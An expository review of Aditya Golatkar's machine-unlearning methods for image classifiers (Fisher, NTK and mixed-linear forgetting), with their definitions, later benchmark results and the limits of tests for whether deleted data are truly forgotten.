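# Aditya Golatkar's methods for making neural networks forget: later influence, known limits, and use for removing model capabilities

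## What Golatkar means by forgetting, and the three methods

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. Anyone who still has the rest of the data can do this perfectly by retraining from scratch on that data alone. But retraining a neural network takes a great deal of time and computing, and a company that receives deletion requests every week would have to do it every week. Between 2019 and 2021, Aditya Golatkar, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published three methods that aim for the same result in image-classification networks without retraining. He wrote all three papers with Alessandro Achille and his adviser, Stefano Soatto. The third came partly out of Amazon Web Services, where Golatkar was an intern in 2020.

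Much of the motive for this work came from privacy law. Golatkar's dissertation, *Unlearning and Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws in California and Canada, which let people demand that a company remove their data from trained networks. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning research, lists his papers up to 2024. The later ones include further work on unlearning and some on copyright protection for image generators.

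A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss, a measure of the network's errors on the training images. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of images, and one pass through all the images is an epoch. A deletion request splits the training data into a forget set, the data to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which is trained on the retain set alone. Exact unlearning guarantees the result that retraining would give. With one exception noted below, Golatkar's methods are approximate unlearning, which tries to come close to that result with less computation.

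### The definition of forgetting

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) count a network as having forgotten images when it resembles a network retrained without them, even if the retrained network still classifies those images correctly. They removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained. The retrained network misclassified only 19.3% of the removed images, because it had learned to recognize the class from its other images. A network that misclassifies all 100 therefore behaves quite differently from one that never saw them, so getting an image wrong does not show that a network has forgotten it.

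Since SGD is random, there is no single retrained model to resemble. Two training runs on the same images end at different weights, so the definition compares probability distributions over weights. Write D for the full training data, R for the retain set and w for the trained weights. Let S be the scrubbing function, Golatkar's word for whatever the owner does to the weights to remove information. Forgetting is complete when

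KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | R) ) = 0.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The distribution on the left is that of the weights after training on all of D and then scrubbing. The one on the right is that of the weights after training on the retain set alone and then applying some function S₀, which may not depend on the forget set. Without that restriction, scrubbing could leave the weights unchanged and S₀ could train a new network on all of D, which would make the divergence zero without any forgetting.

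The function S₀ is easy to overlook, but it matters. In practice it adds the same kind of noise as S does, so the definition compares the scrubbed network with a retrained network that has itself suffered some damage. A useless network can pass. If S and S₀ both set every weight to the same constant, the divergence is zero and nothing is left to classify with. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimized a sum, which they called the Forgetting Lagrangian:

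(expected loss on the retain set after scrubbing) + λ × (the KL divergence above).

A large λ favours thorough forgetting and a small one favours accuracy. All three methods live somewhere on this trade-off.

The definition is weaker than differential privacy, which guarantees that no single training example has much effect on the result. Differential privacy protects every example and constrains training from the start, while under this definition the owner trains normally and makes the model forget only the examples someone later asks to withdraw.

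### Readout functions and the Streisand effect

An attacker who wants to know whether a network once saw the forget set will measure something. Golatkar's term for any such measurement is a readout function. No calculation on the weights can increase the divergence between two distributions of weights, so if the distributions match, every readout matches as well. The trouble is that for a real network nobody can compute the divergence directly. The papers give upper bounds on it, and otherwise fall back on a handful of particular readouts:

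- error on the retain set and on unseen test images, which should stay low;
- error on the forget set, which should equal the retrained model's;
- relearn time, the number of epochs of further training before the loss on the forget set drops below a threshold (a network that relearns very fast probably still held the information);
- confidence, meaning how sharply the network's output probabilities favour one class;
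- membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from the outputs whether an image was in the training data;
- activation distance, the average gap between the output probabilities of the scrubbed and the retrained model.

The 2019 paper measured forgetting by the error rates, relearn time and confidence. The second paper introduced membership inference, and the third introduced activation distance as a separate measure.

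Measuring only the error on the forgotten data can be misleading. When the task was to delete a whole CIFAR-10 class, training the network to do worse on that class raised its error there to 100%, the same as a model retrained without the class. But the network relearned the class quickly, which suggests that much of the information had stayed in the weights even though the outputs had changed.

Clumsy deletion can make the data easier to spot, which Golatkar and colleagues called the Streisand effect, after the way trying to suppress something draws attention to it. One of their comparison methods gave the forget set random labels and continued training. Afterwards, the network's confidence on those images clustered around the level of random guessing. A network usually favors one class, often the right one, when it sees a new image of a familiar class, so an attacker could pick out the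 deleted images by the network's unusually low confidence. For the same reason, a membership attack should succeed exactly as often as it does against the retrained model, and a lower success rate is also a warning sign.

### Fisher forgetting

If the owner shifts the weights and adds Gaussian noise to them, the divergence depends on the gap between the shifted weights and the retrained ones, relative to the size of the noise. The owner can therefore reduce the divergence by moving the weights closer to the retrained ones or by adding more noise.

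The Newton step closes the gap. Let B be the Hessian of the retain-set loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss were a perfect quadratic bowl, one step of −B⁻¹∇L_R(w), where ∇L_R is the gradient of the retain-set loss, would land at the bottom, just where training on the retain set would have ended. Real losses are not perfect bowls. Golatkar and colleagues covered the remaining error with noise, which gives the noisy Newton step:

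S(w) = w − B⁻¹∇L_R(w) + (λσ²)^(1/4) B^(−1/4) n.

Here n is standard Gaussian noise and σ² is the variance of the error that remains after the shift. The fourth root comes from minimizing the Lagrangian. For a single weight with curvature b, noise of variance v raises the retain-set loss by bv/2, and the forgetting term contributes λσ²/(2v). Their sum is smallest at v = √(λσ²/b), so the noise has standard deviation (λσ²/b)^(1/4).

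For a deep network the Hessian is too expensive to compute. The authors replaced it with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Even this has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, a million million for a network with a million of them, so they kept only its diagonal. That treats each weight as if it acted alone. In their experiments the diagonal proved too crude for computing the Newton shift, though good enough for deciding where to put noise. They dropped the shift. What remains is Fisher forgetting:

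S(w) = w + (λσ²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n.

Consider two weights with Fisher values of 100 and 0.01. The fourth roots of these values are about 3.16 and 0.316, so the second weight receives ten times as much noise as the first. The network's outputs on the retained images depend heavily on the first weight, which the method barely changes. They depend little on the second, so any useful information it holds probably concerns the forget set, and the noise destroys it.

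The supplement to the paper reports that F^(−1/2) worked better in the experiments than F^(−1/4), which would make the ratio in the example 1 to 100. The exponent −1/4 follows from assuming that the leftover error is equally large in all directions. If the error is instead larger where the loss is flat, in proportion to the inverse of the curvature, the same optimality condition gives −1/2, so the experiments don't necessarily contradict the theory.

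More seriously, without the shift nothing moves the network towards the retrained model, so the method works only if the two were close to begin with. To keep them close, the authors first trained each network on a separate set of images, then fine-tuned it (trained it further at a low learning rate) on the data from which they would later delete. The original and retrained networks therefore start fine-tuning from the same weights and have less time to drift apart. However, the method cannot guarantee the removal of anything the network learned in the first stage.

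F in the scrubbing formula is the Fisher matrix on the retain set, so computing it requires running the retained images through the network. The paper offers an alternative for owners who stored the Hessian for the full data at the end of training. They can subtract the forget set's contribution to obtain the retain set's Hessian. The abstract's claim that scrubbing needs no access to the original training data holds only for these owners.

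The CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 deleted images gave these averages over three runs:

| | Test error | Error on forget set | Error on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retrained model (the target) | 14.6% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Further training on the retain set | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random labels | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Removing the class from the output layer | 21.0% | 100.0% | 9.9% |
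| Fisher forgetting | 19.8% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Variational forgetting | 20.9% | 6.3% | 8.8% |

Variational forgetting is a variant in which an optimizer searches for the largest noise it can add without raising the retain-set loss too much. Fisher forgetting came near the target on the forget set, and the network took longer to relearn the deleted images than it did with the simple alternatives. But test error rose by about five percentage points, and the network misclassified 8.0% of images that the original network had classified perfectly. The match on the forget set was also unreliable. On Lacuna-10, a set of celebrity faces that Golatkar and his coauthors assembled, the error on 100 deleted images was 8.0%, compared with 15.3% after retraining.

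### NTK forgetting

The second method puts the shift back. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, started from the observation that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little from their pre-trained values w₀. Over so short a distance one can treat the network's output on an image x as linear in the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f₀(x) records how the output on x responds to each weight. Take the inner product of the gradients for two images and you know how much a training step on one will change the output on the other. The table of all these products is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written Θ. For a linear model with a squared-error loss, the kernel gives the end point of training in closed form. The authors wrote down the end point for the full data and the end point for the retain set, and subtracted. The difference is a single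 jump:

h(w) = w + P G_fᵀ M V.

The columns of G_fᵀ are the gradients of the forget-set images. M and V set how far the weights move along each gradient, based on the kernel and the gap between the correct labels and the pre-trained network's outputs. P is a projection that removes the part of each gradient that lies in the span of the retained images' gradients. Moving the weights along the remainder doesn't change the linearized output on any retained image.

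The Newton step is hard to repair because, in a network with more weights than training data, the Hessian of the linearized model is singular, meaning it has no inverse. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output is w₁ + w₂ on the retained example and w₁ on the forgotten example, both with target 1. Starting from (0, 0), training on both examples ends at (1, 0), while training on the retained example alone ends at (0.5, 0.5), so the correct jump is (−0.5, 0.5). But at (1, 0) the retained example already fits perfectly, so its gradient is zero, and its loss is equally low everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The Hessian contains no information about where on that line training would have stopped. The kernel method finds the correct point because it uses the starting point and the fact that training on the retained example can move the weights only in the direction (1, 1).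 Its jump is perpendicular to that direction, as P requires.

Real networks are not linear, so the method needed adjustments, which the supplement describes. Linearizing around the trained weights gave a better direction than linearizing around the pre-trained ones, although in theory the two should agree. The predicted jump also tended to be too short, so Golatkar and his coauthors rescaled it with a geometric construction they called the "trapezium trick", which uses the distance between the real and the linearized solutions. Finally, they added Gaussian noise with covariance λF⁻¹ to cover the remaining error. The noise's standard deviation therefore scales with F to the power −1/2, which had worked better in the earlier experiments.

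The tests were small. Golatkar and his co-authors fine-tuned each network on 500 images, 100 from each of five classes, and deleted 25 of them. NTK forgetting fell within the range of the retrained models on error rates, relearn time and a membership attack. Fisher forgetting, which lacks the shift, needed so much noise to reach the same error on the forget set that its results on the retain and test sets worsened. It also showed signs of the Streisand effect under the membership attack. The pattern held for two network designs and three image collections. The paper describes NTK forgetting as "not yet scalable to production level", since the computation needed for the projection grows with the square of the number of retained images. Golatkar published code for both methods in his repository *SelectiveForgetting*.

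### Mixed-linear forgetting

NTK forgetting uses a linear model to predict what a non-linear network would have done, and the prediction gets worse as the data set grows. In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) removed this mismatch by making the part of the network that must forget linear in its weights. The only approximation left is in the numerical calculation.

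They divided the data first. Core data are images that nobody will ask to withdraw, such as ImageNet, a large public collection that many groups use for pre-training. User data are everything that might have to go. The core weights c learn from the core data in the ordinary way and then stay fixed. A second set, the user weights u, learns from the user data and enters the model only linearly:

f(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x)·u.

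The first term is the core network's output, and the second is a first-order estimate of how fine-tuning would change it. The model is linear in u but highly non-linear in the image x, so it can do more than a simple classifier on top of a fixed network.

The user weights minimize a squared error plus a penalty (μ/2)‖u‖² on their size. This loss is a true quadratic bowl, and the penalty makes its Hessian H invertible, so the singularity that defeated the Newton step is gone. With g for the gradient of the loss on the retain set, the step u − H⁻¹g leads exactly to the retrained solution. H is still far too large to store, let alone invert. The authors got round this by searching for the vector v that minimizes

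½vᵀHv − gᵀv.

At the minimum, Hv = g, so v is the required step. SGD can find v without building H, because vᵀHv is a sum of squared terms ‖∇f_c(x)·v‖² over the retained images, plus μ‖v‖². Each squared term takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. The scrubbed weights are u − v plus a little Gaussian noise, which hides the error left by stopping SGD early.

Deleting all the user data at once is much simpler and only requires setting u to zero. The core weights never changed in response to a user image, and the gradients ∇f_c(x) depend only on the core weights, so the user data affected only u. Zeroing u therefore restores the core network exactly as it was before any user data arrived. This is the exception mentioned above, a case of exact unlearning.

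Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, a standard image network of realistic size, with six collections of photographs. They deleted 10% of the training data in ten successive requests. Each request took two to three passes over the data, 16 to 25 times fewer than the 50 needed to retrain the user weights. The appendix gives four passes for three of the collections, which lowers the saving to about 12 times. The scrubbed models were close to retrained ones on the readouts, including relearn time, where Fisher forgetting failed. The mixed-linear model's test error on these tasks was also comparable to that of an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50.

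Some of these results depend on generous conditions. The retrained model in the comparison is itself a mixed-linear model, so the results don't show how well the method would scrub a conventional network that has already been trained. For the two datasets with the finest distinctions, aircraft types and bird species, Golatkar and his coauthors placed 30% of the training images in the core set, which is exempt from deletion requests. On the aircraft images, this improved both accuracy and forgetting compared with ImageNet alone. A stronger penalty μ also makes forgetting easier, but past a certain point it hurts accuracy. Golatkar and his coauthors wrote that removing information efficiently from an ordinary, highly non-linear deep network "still remains an unsolved problem at large".

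## How the methods fared in later benchmarks, and what was built on them

### The cost of the kernel

Golatkar and his co-authors admitted that NTK forgetting was not ready for production. One obstacle is the size of its kernel matrix. A classifier has one output per class, and the kernel pairs every output on every retained image with every other, so it has (classes × retained images)² entries. In the original experiments, 475 retained images in five classes gave 2,375 outputs and about 5.6 million entries, which take up 23 megabytes at four bytes each. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, in ten classes, give 500,000 outputs and 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries, or one terabyte, and the method has to invert a matrix of roughly this size. In a language model the vocabulary takes the place of the classes, so a single text of 1,000 words, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about ten thousand terabytes.

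On small data sets, the gradients take up more storage than the kernel. A network with a million weights has a gradient of a million numbers for each of the 2,375 outputs, which takes 9.5 gigabytes. This probably explains the 35.91 gigabytes of extra storage that Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) measured for NTK forgetting in *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods. Fisher forgetting needs very little storage because it keeps only one Fisher value per weight.

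### Removing a whole class

Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru (2022), in *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*, tested both methods on Small-CIFAR-5, the five-class data set from Golatkar's experiments, using his training procedure. They deleted an entire class instead of the 25 images he had deleted. A model retrained without a class never predicts it, so the target was 100% error on that class.

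| | Error on the deleted images | Error on unseen images of that class | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.3% | 7.0% | – |
| Fisher forgetting | 6.0% | 5.6% | 142.0 s |
| NTK forgetting | 23.0% | 20.3% | 141.9 s |
| Retrained model | 100.0% | 100.0% | 9.8 s |

Fisher forgetting did worse than leaving the network alone. It took 14 times as long as retraining, raised the error on the whole test set from 26.7% to 33.2%, and left the network slightly better at recognizing the class it was supposed to forget. One possible reason is that the weights that receive the most Gaussian noise include those that feed the output for the deleted class, and random noise there can raise that output as easily as lower it.

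Much simpler procedures came closer to the target. Goel and colleagues froze the early layers of a network, reset the last ten and retrained them on the retain set. This gave 97.8% error on the deleted images in 10.8 seconds, though full retraining took only 12.3 seconds in that set-up. Continuing to train the last ten layers without resetting them gave 82.0% in about five seconds. These networks came from a different training procedure, so the fair comparison for each method is with the retrained model from its own set-up. Even so, the gap is too large for the difference in training to explain fully.

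### The interclass confusion test

Removing a class is actually an easy test to pass. In a larger experiment on CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a 110-layer network and got 100% error on the deleted class, the same as full retraining. The other 109 layers had not changed at all. They wanted a test that would detect what remained in those layers, and devised the interclass confusion test:

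1. Choose two classes, say cats and dogs, and swap the labels on some of their training images.
2. Train the network on everything, including the wrong labels.
3. Declare all the mislabelled images to be the forget set, and apply the unlearning method.
4. Count how many images of cats the network still calls dogs, and the reverse.

The count on the forget set measures memorization of particular wrong labels, while the count on unseen test images measures whether the network has generalized from them, which a membership attack on individual images would miss. With 4,000 mislabelled images, the original network swapped 901 test images and the retrained network 180. Retraining only the final layer left 624 swaps, so most of the confusion had survived in a network that passed the class-removal test perfectly. Retraining ten layers left 354 and retraining fifty left 210, so traces of the wrong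 labels extended through about half the network.

NTK forgetting did much better here than on class removal. On Small-CIFAR-5, it cut error on unseen images of the two confused classes from 58.6% to 25.1%, compared with 18.3% for the retrained model. Fisher forgetting reached only 56.0%. Goel and colleagues judged NTK forgetting poor at removing the general lesson, since training just the final layer for longer gave 20.0%. But that figure comes from their own training procedure, where the retrained model scored 14.5%. NTK forgetting and final-layer training each closed about five-sixths of the gap between the original model's error and the retrained model's error under the same procedure.

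A plausible reason the same method repairs swapped labels but fails to remove a class is that removing a class requires a larger change to the network. The retained images still contain correctly labelled cats and dogs, so the repaired network need not differ much from the confused one. A network that has never seen a class gives quite different outputs on all images of that class, and a linear approximation around the trained weights is least reliable for such a large change.

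### SCRUB and the choice of goal

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, repeated the confusion test with a new method of their own, SCRUB. (Despite the name, it doesn't use Golatkar's scrubbing formulas.) SCRUB starts with two copies of the trained network. One, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, learns to agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set, by minimizing

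α × (divergence from the teacher on the retain set) + γ × (ordinary loss on the retain set) − (divergence from the teacher on the forget set).

The divergence is the KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities. Training for both aims at once was unstable, so the procedure alternates between passes over the forget set and the retain set, then finishes with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage. It requires no kernel or Fisher matrix and doesn't assume that the solution lies close to the original weights, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

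Kurmanji and colleagues used Golatkar's small data set, network designs and pre-training, and mislabelled 50 images in each of two classes. The results below were measured on unseen images of those classes and averaged over three runs.

| | Error, ResNet | Images still swapped, ResNet | Error, All-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.0% | 92.0 | 49.0% |
| Retrained model | 24.0% | 18.3 | 19.0% |
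| SCRUB | 19.0% | 19.7 | 26.0% |
| NTK forgetting | 37.5% | 52.0 | 36.7% |
| Bad Teacher | 47.3% | 27.0 | 39.3% |
| Fisher forgetting | 51.5% | 79.0 | 56.8% |

NTK forgetting came second to SCRUB among the eight unlearning methods on both networks, and with the ResNet it kept the retain-set error for these classes at zero. When only swapped images were counted, it came third, behind Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate a randomly initialized one on the forget set. But Bad Teacher reduced the swaps partly by assigning the images to other wrong classes, as its high total error shows. Fisher forgetting hardly helped the ResNet and made the All-CNN worse.

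Yet Kurmanji and colleagues write in the same paper that NTK forgetting "performs poorly across the board in terms of forgetting". This is partly because they did not assume that forgetting has a single goal. They distinguished removing biases, where the error on the forget set should be as high as possible, from resolving confusion and from protecting privacy, where the error should match the retrained model's. In the bias experiments on the small data set, the forget set was 25 of the 100 images in a class. A network retrained without those images would still recognize some of them because it had learned from the other 75. NTK forgetting aims to reproduce that network, so ranking methods by how high their error is penalizes it for achieving its aim.

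SCRUB has the opposite problem. When Kurmanji and colleagues used it to delete 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet, a simple membership attack identified the deleted images with 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% on the original network and 54.0% on the retrained one. Deletion had made the images easier to identify, which is Golatkar's Streisand effect again. To counter this, Kurmanji and colleagues saved the network after every epoch, measured the final network's error on unseen images of the same class, and went back to the saved version whose error on the deleted images was closest to that value. This "rewinding" reduced the attack's accuracy to 58.7%.

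### How far the assumptions excuse the results

Kurmanji and colleagues hypothesized that Fisher and NTK forgetting did poorly because both assume that the retrained weights lie near the original ones. This assumption requires stable training and a small forget set, and Golatkar's pre-training also helps keep the weights close. The forget set was 5% of the training data in his NTK experiments, but about 20% in the later class-removal and confusion experiments on the small data set. A poor score under these conditions shows that the method has a limited range, but does not refute the original results.

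The excuse is only partly convincing, because Golatkar and his co-authors had deleted a whole CIFAR-10 class in their 2019 experiments. Kurmanji and colleagues also found that Fisher forgetting raised the error more successfully when they deleted an entire class from the full CIFAR-10 than when they deleted 100 images. Deleting a whole class therefore can't by itself explain the failure on Small-CIFAR-5. The full data set has ten classes with thousands of images in each, which changes both the Fisher values and the share of the data being deleted. The result also depends on the strength of the noise, λ, which the theory leaves the user to choose.

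A model owner who receives a deletion request has little use for a method that works only when the request is small, the network has the right training history and λ is set correctly. Choosing λ by comparison with a retrained model would require the retraining that the method is meant to avoid.

### Larger benchmarks

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on nine combinations of data set and network, deleting a random 10% of the training images each time. They removed most of the uncertainty about tuning by giving every method three searches of 100 settings each, and then ran each method on ten differently initialized networks. Fisher forgetting came last in both main rankings, one for matching the retrained model's accuracy and one for resisting a membership attack. It failed to produce the required ten usable networks in all nine combinations. They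 did not test NTK or mixed-linear forgetting.

The set-up put Fisher forgetting at a disadvantage in one respect. Cadet and colleagues wanted methods that work on any trained network, so they left out the pre-training that keeps the original and retrained weights close. But deployed networks rarely come with that preparation, and other methods worked without it. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set tied for first place on accuracy. In Golatkar's 2019 experiment, fine-tuning had left the error on the forget set at 0.0%. With tuned settings, Cadet and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet went from classifying 98% of the forgotten CIFAR-100 images correctly to 55%, the same as the retrained model.

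Adding noise to the weights still seems to be a workable approach. Two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, Confuse-Finetune-Weaken and Repeated-Noise-Injection, do this, and both reached the top group for resisting the membership attack in seven of the nine combinations. Unlike Fisher forgetting, they train on the retain set after adding noise, which lets the network recover lost accuracy. Golatkar's method relies on the Fisher values to place the noise so well that the network needs no further training, and the evidence suggests that the values are not accurate enough for that.

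Li and colleagues tested both Fisher and NTK forgetting in MUBox, using Golatkar's experimental setting. When the task was to delete a whole class, NTK forgetting preserved the network but removed too little, since the network still recognized at least 85% of the class's images. After Fisher forgetting, it recognized about half of them, but accuracy on the retained images dropped from 100% to 65.3%. These results agree with the earlier ones.

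Some of the other MUBox figures need more caution. In the test that deleted random images from all classes, the network misclassified 52% of the forget set after Fisher forgetting, an accuracy of 48%. Li and colleagues report this as 42.1 points below the retrained model. That puts the retrained model at 90.1%, which is the accuracy of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, not of one retrained in Golatkar's setting. Because the original networks in the two settings differ by 12 points in test accuracy, the comparison is little evidence of how well the method forgets. Deleting a whole class avoids this problem, because any retrained model should score zero on that class.

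A similar mismatch may explain why papers disagree about speed. Li and colleagues report that Fisher forgetting took 1.6% of the time of retraining and NTK forgetting 4.6%, but Goel and colleagues found both far slower than retraining, and Kurmanji and colleagues found the same for Fisher forgetting. In MUBox's partial-deletion tests, nearly all the attack scores for the two methods are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the forget set had 25 images. If Li and colleagues ran the two methods on a few hundred images and compared their running time with that of retraining on 50,000, most of the apparent time saving would come from the smaller data set.

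### What later researchers reused

Golatkar's definitions and experimental materials have lasted better than his algorithms. Kurmanji and colleagues reused his data sets, including Lacuna-10, a set of celebrity faces, and ran his published code. Li and colleagues credit the 2019 paper for their definition of exact unlearning but leave out the function S₀. This makes their definition stricter, because any accuracy lost to noise counts against the method.

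Later work mostly cites mixed-linear forgetting as background. MUBox cites it but does not include it among the 23 methods, and including it would be hard because the owner must build the network for it from the start. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that it avoids the quadratic cost of the kernel, but object that it needs a large set of core data for pre-training, from which nothing will ever have to be removed. They say no such set exists for medical images, for example. A hospital could pre-train on public photographs instead, but Golatkar's results on aircraft show that core data closer to the task can improve both accuracy and forgetting. More useful core data are also more likely to include something that someone will one day have the right to remove. A single successful request would then force the owner to retrain the core network and everything built on it.

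Two later methods reuse the technical ideas more directly. Fast-NTK, from 2023, applies the kernel calculation to a small part of the network's weights, such as those in its normalization layers, and leaves the rest fixed. This reduces the storage for gradients in proportion, so using 1% of a million weights cuts the 9.5 gigabytes in the earlier example to 95 megabytes. The kernel stays the same size because it has one entry for every pair of outputs, regardless of the number of weights.

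Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Jack Foster, Stefan Schoepf and Alexandra Brintrup published in 2024, starts from Fisher values but adds no noise. Fisher forgetting measures each weight's importance only on the retain set, whereas SSD calculates it separately on the forget set and the full training data. SSD then shrinks weights that matter disproportionately for the forget set towards zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It needs no further training.

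In the MUBox tests, SSD worked very well for deleting a whole class. Accuracy on the deleted class fell to zero, accuracy on the retained images stayed at 100%, and test accuracy was 83.8%, against 84.2% for the retrained model. Deleting 1,000 random images from all ten classes reduced test accuracy from 93.2% to 50.1%, presumably because no weights were specific to those images. Li and colleagues used the settings from the original papers without tuning them, which may have made the drop larger. When the task was to delete 1,000 of the 5,000 images in one class, SSD removed the network's ability to recognize the class, rather than just the influence of those images. Its accuracy on them fell to zero, although a network that had never seen them still recognized 93.4%.

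## Whether any test can show that the information is gone

Benchmarks rank forgetting methods by how closely their results match those of a model retrained without the deleted data. But someone who asks a company to delete her photographs wants to know whether the network still holds information about them. Golatkar's papers offer two kinds of evidence on this: an upper limit on the information that remains, and a set of readouts to compare with those of a retrained model.

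### The information bound

The definition of forgetting compares two distributions of weights, and nobody can compute the divergence between them for a deep network. In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues got round this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. With a fixed seed, training on the full data always ends at the same weights w, and training on the retain set always ends at the same weights w′. Suppose that scrubbing shifts w to h(w) and adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and that the retrained weights receive the same kind of noise. The divergence for that seed is then

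½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′),

which is half the squared distance between the two sets of weights, measured in units of the noise. The average over all seeds is the local forgetting bound, and the true divergence cannot exceed it.

The amount of information left in the weights can be much smaller than the bound, though. Suppose there are only two seeds, both equally likely. With the first, training on the full data gives weights A and training on the retain set gives weights B. With the second, the results are swapped. Both datasets then produce the same distribution of weights, so the weights contain no information about which dataset was used, but the bound still counts the whole distance between A and B for each seed.

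The formula contains w′, the weights of the retrained model. Computing the bound therefore requires retraining the network without the forget set, and an owner who has done that can use the retrained network instead. The bound helps researchers judge a method, but it is no use for certifying a deletion request. The published estimates are also rough. According to the appendix, the bound is based on a single seed, but the caption of the results table describes averages over three. Perhaps each of three runs produced one estimate.

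The values are in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For a small logistic regression, Golatkar and colleagues could train 100 times with different seeds and estimate the distributions directly, and after scrubbing less than 1 nat remained. For their convolutional network, the bounds were much larger:

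| Deleted data | Fisher forgetting | Variational forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faces from Lacuna-10 | 3,300 nats | 3,000 nats |
| 100 images from CIFAR-10 | 33,400 nats | 21,600 nats |
| One whole class of CIFAR-10 | 458,100 nats | 371,500 nats |

Fisher forgetting's 33,400 nats come to 334 nats, or about 60 bytes, for each deleted CIFAR-10 image. That is nearly 500 times the information needed to tell whether the image was in the training data, and enough for a crude description of the picture.

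Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well an attacker can tell a scrubbed network from a retrained one. If he receives one network, with even odds of it being either kind, and the divergence is K nats, his chance of guessing correctly is at most ½ + ½√(K/2). At 1 nat, this limit is about 85%. Lowering it to 55% requires a divergence of 0.02 nats, and at 2 nats or more the inequality guarantees no protection.

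The bound grows so large because it adds up small differences over all the weights. If each of a million weights is off by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, the total is about 31,000 nats. A large upper bound doesn't prove that information leaked, since the true divergence may be tiny, but it doesn't rule out a leak either. For deep networks, the case for Fisher forgetting therefore depends on the readouts.

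### The guarantee for mixed-linear forgetting

Mixed-linear forgetting has a better theoretical basis. Its user weights minimize a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Retraining and scrubbing both move towards that point, and the theory of SGD limits how far each can be from it after a given number of steps. Golatkar and colleagues could therefore limit the distance between scrubbed and retrained weights without computing the retrained ones. After any number of deletion requests of equal size, the remaining information is at most

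[c₀γ^τ (c₁r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²)] / [1 − (1 + α)γ^τ], where γ = 1 − μ²/β².

Here τ is the number of SGD steps per request, r the fraction of the data in each request, σ the size of the noise, d the number of weights and B the batch size. μ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and β is the largest curvature of the loss. The c's are constants, and α is a small positive number that keeps the denominator positive. More steps shrink γ^τ but not the c₂ term, which comes from the randomness of SGD. Reducing that term takes larger batches or a larger σ.

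The theorem assumes a quadratic loss, a penalty on the weights and core data that nobody will ever withdraw. It also assumes a small, constant learning rate and no momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The experiments used a changing learning rate and heavy momentum. On CIFAR-10, μ was 0.0005, and three passes over the data in batches of 64 come to about 2,300 steps. With these values, even if β were only 1, which is low for a network of this kind, γ^τ would be 0.9994. Multiplying the number of weights, d, by this factor would barely reduce it, so the bound would be useless in practice.

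The paper plots much smaller amounts of remaining information but gives no formula for the plotted values. One step of the proof would give them by dividing the squared distance between the scrubbed and retrained weights by σ², but this again requires retraining. Convexity does guarantee that further computation brings the scrubbed weights closer to the correct weights, apart from the randomness of SGD. Fisher and NTK forgetting have no such guarantee on an ordinary deep network.

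### From matching readouts to forgetting

Written out in full, the argument from the readouts is this:

1. A model retrained on the retain set holds no information that only the forget set could supply.
2. If scrubbed and retrained models have the same distribution of weights, no measurement can tell them apart.
3. On the measurements taken, the scrubbed model matches the retrained one.
4. So the scrubbed model holds no such information either.

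The conclusion does not follow, because a handful of identical readouts does not guarantee identical distributions.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022), an expanded version of the group's benchmark paper, proved that a match in weights and test error can be misleading. Two linear networks can be arbitrarily close in both, yet differ almost as much as possible in adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs altered to cause mistakes) and in fairness (the gap in accuracy between groups). Closeness in weights means little because dividing all of a linear classifier's weights by a million does not change its decisions if they depend only on the sign of its output. Two classifiers that make opposite decisions can therefore both have weights near zero, and so be very close to each other.

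The theorem shows that such pairs exist for a specially constructed data distribution, but it does not show that unlearning often produces them. It does not affect Golatkar's definition, because the divergence measures distance relative to the noise. If the divergence is near zero, every readout must match, including robustness and fairness. The theorem does undermine the use of weight distance and test error as substitutes for the divergence, which nobody can compute.

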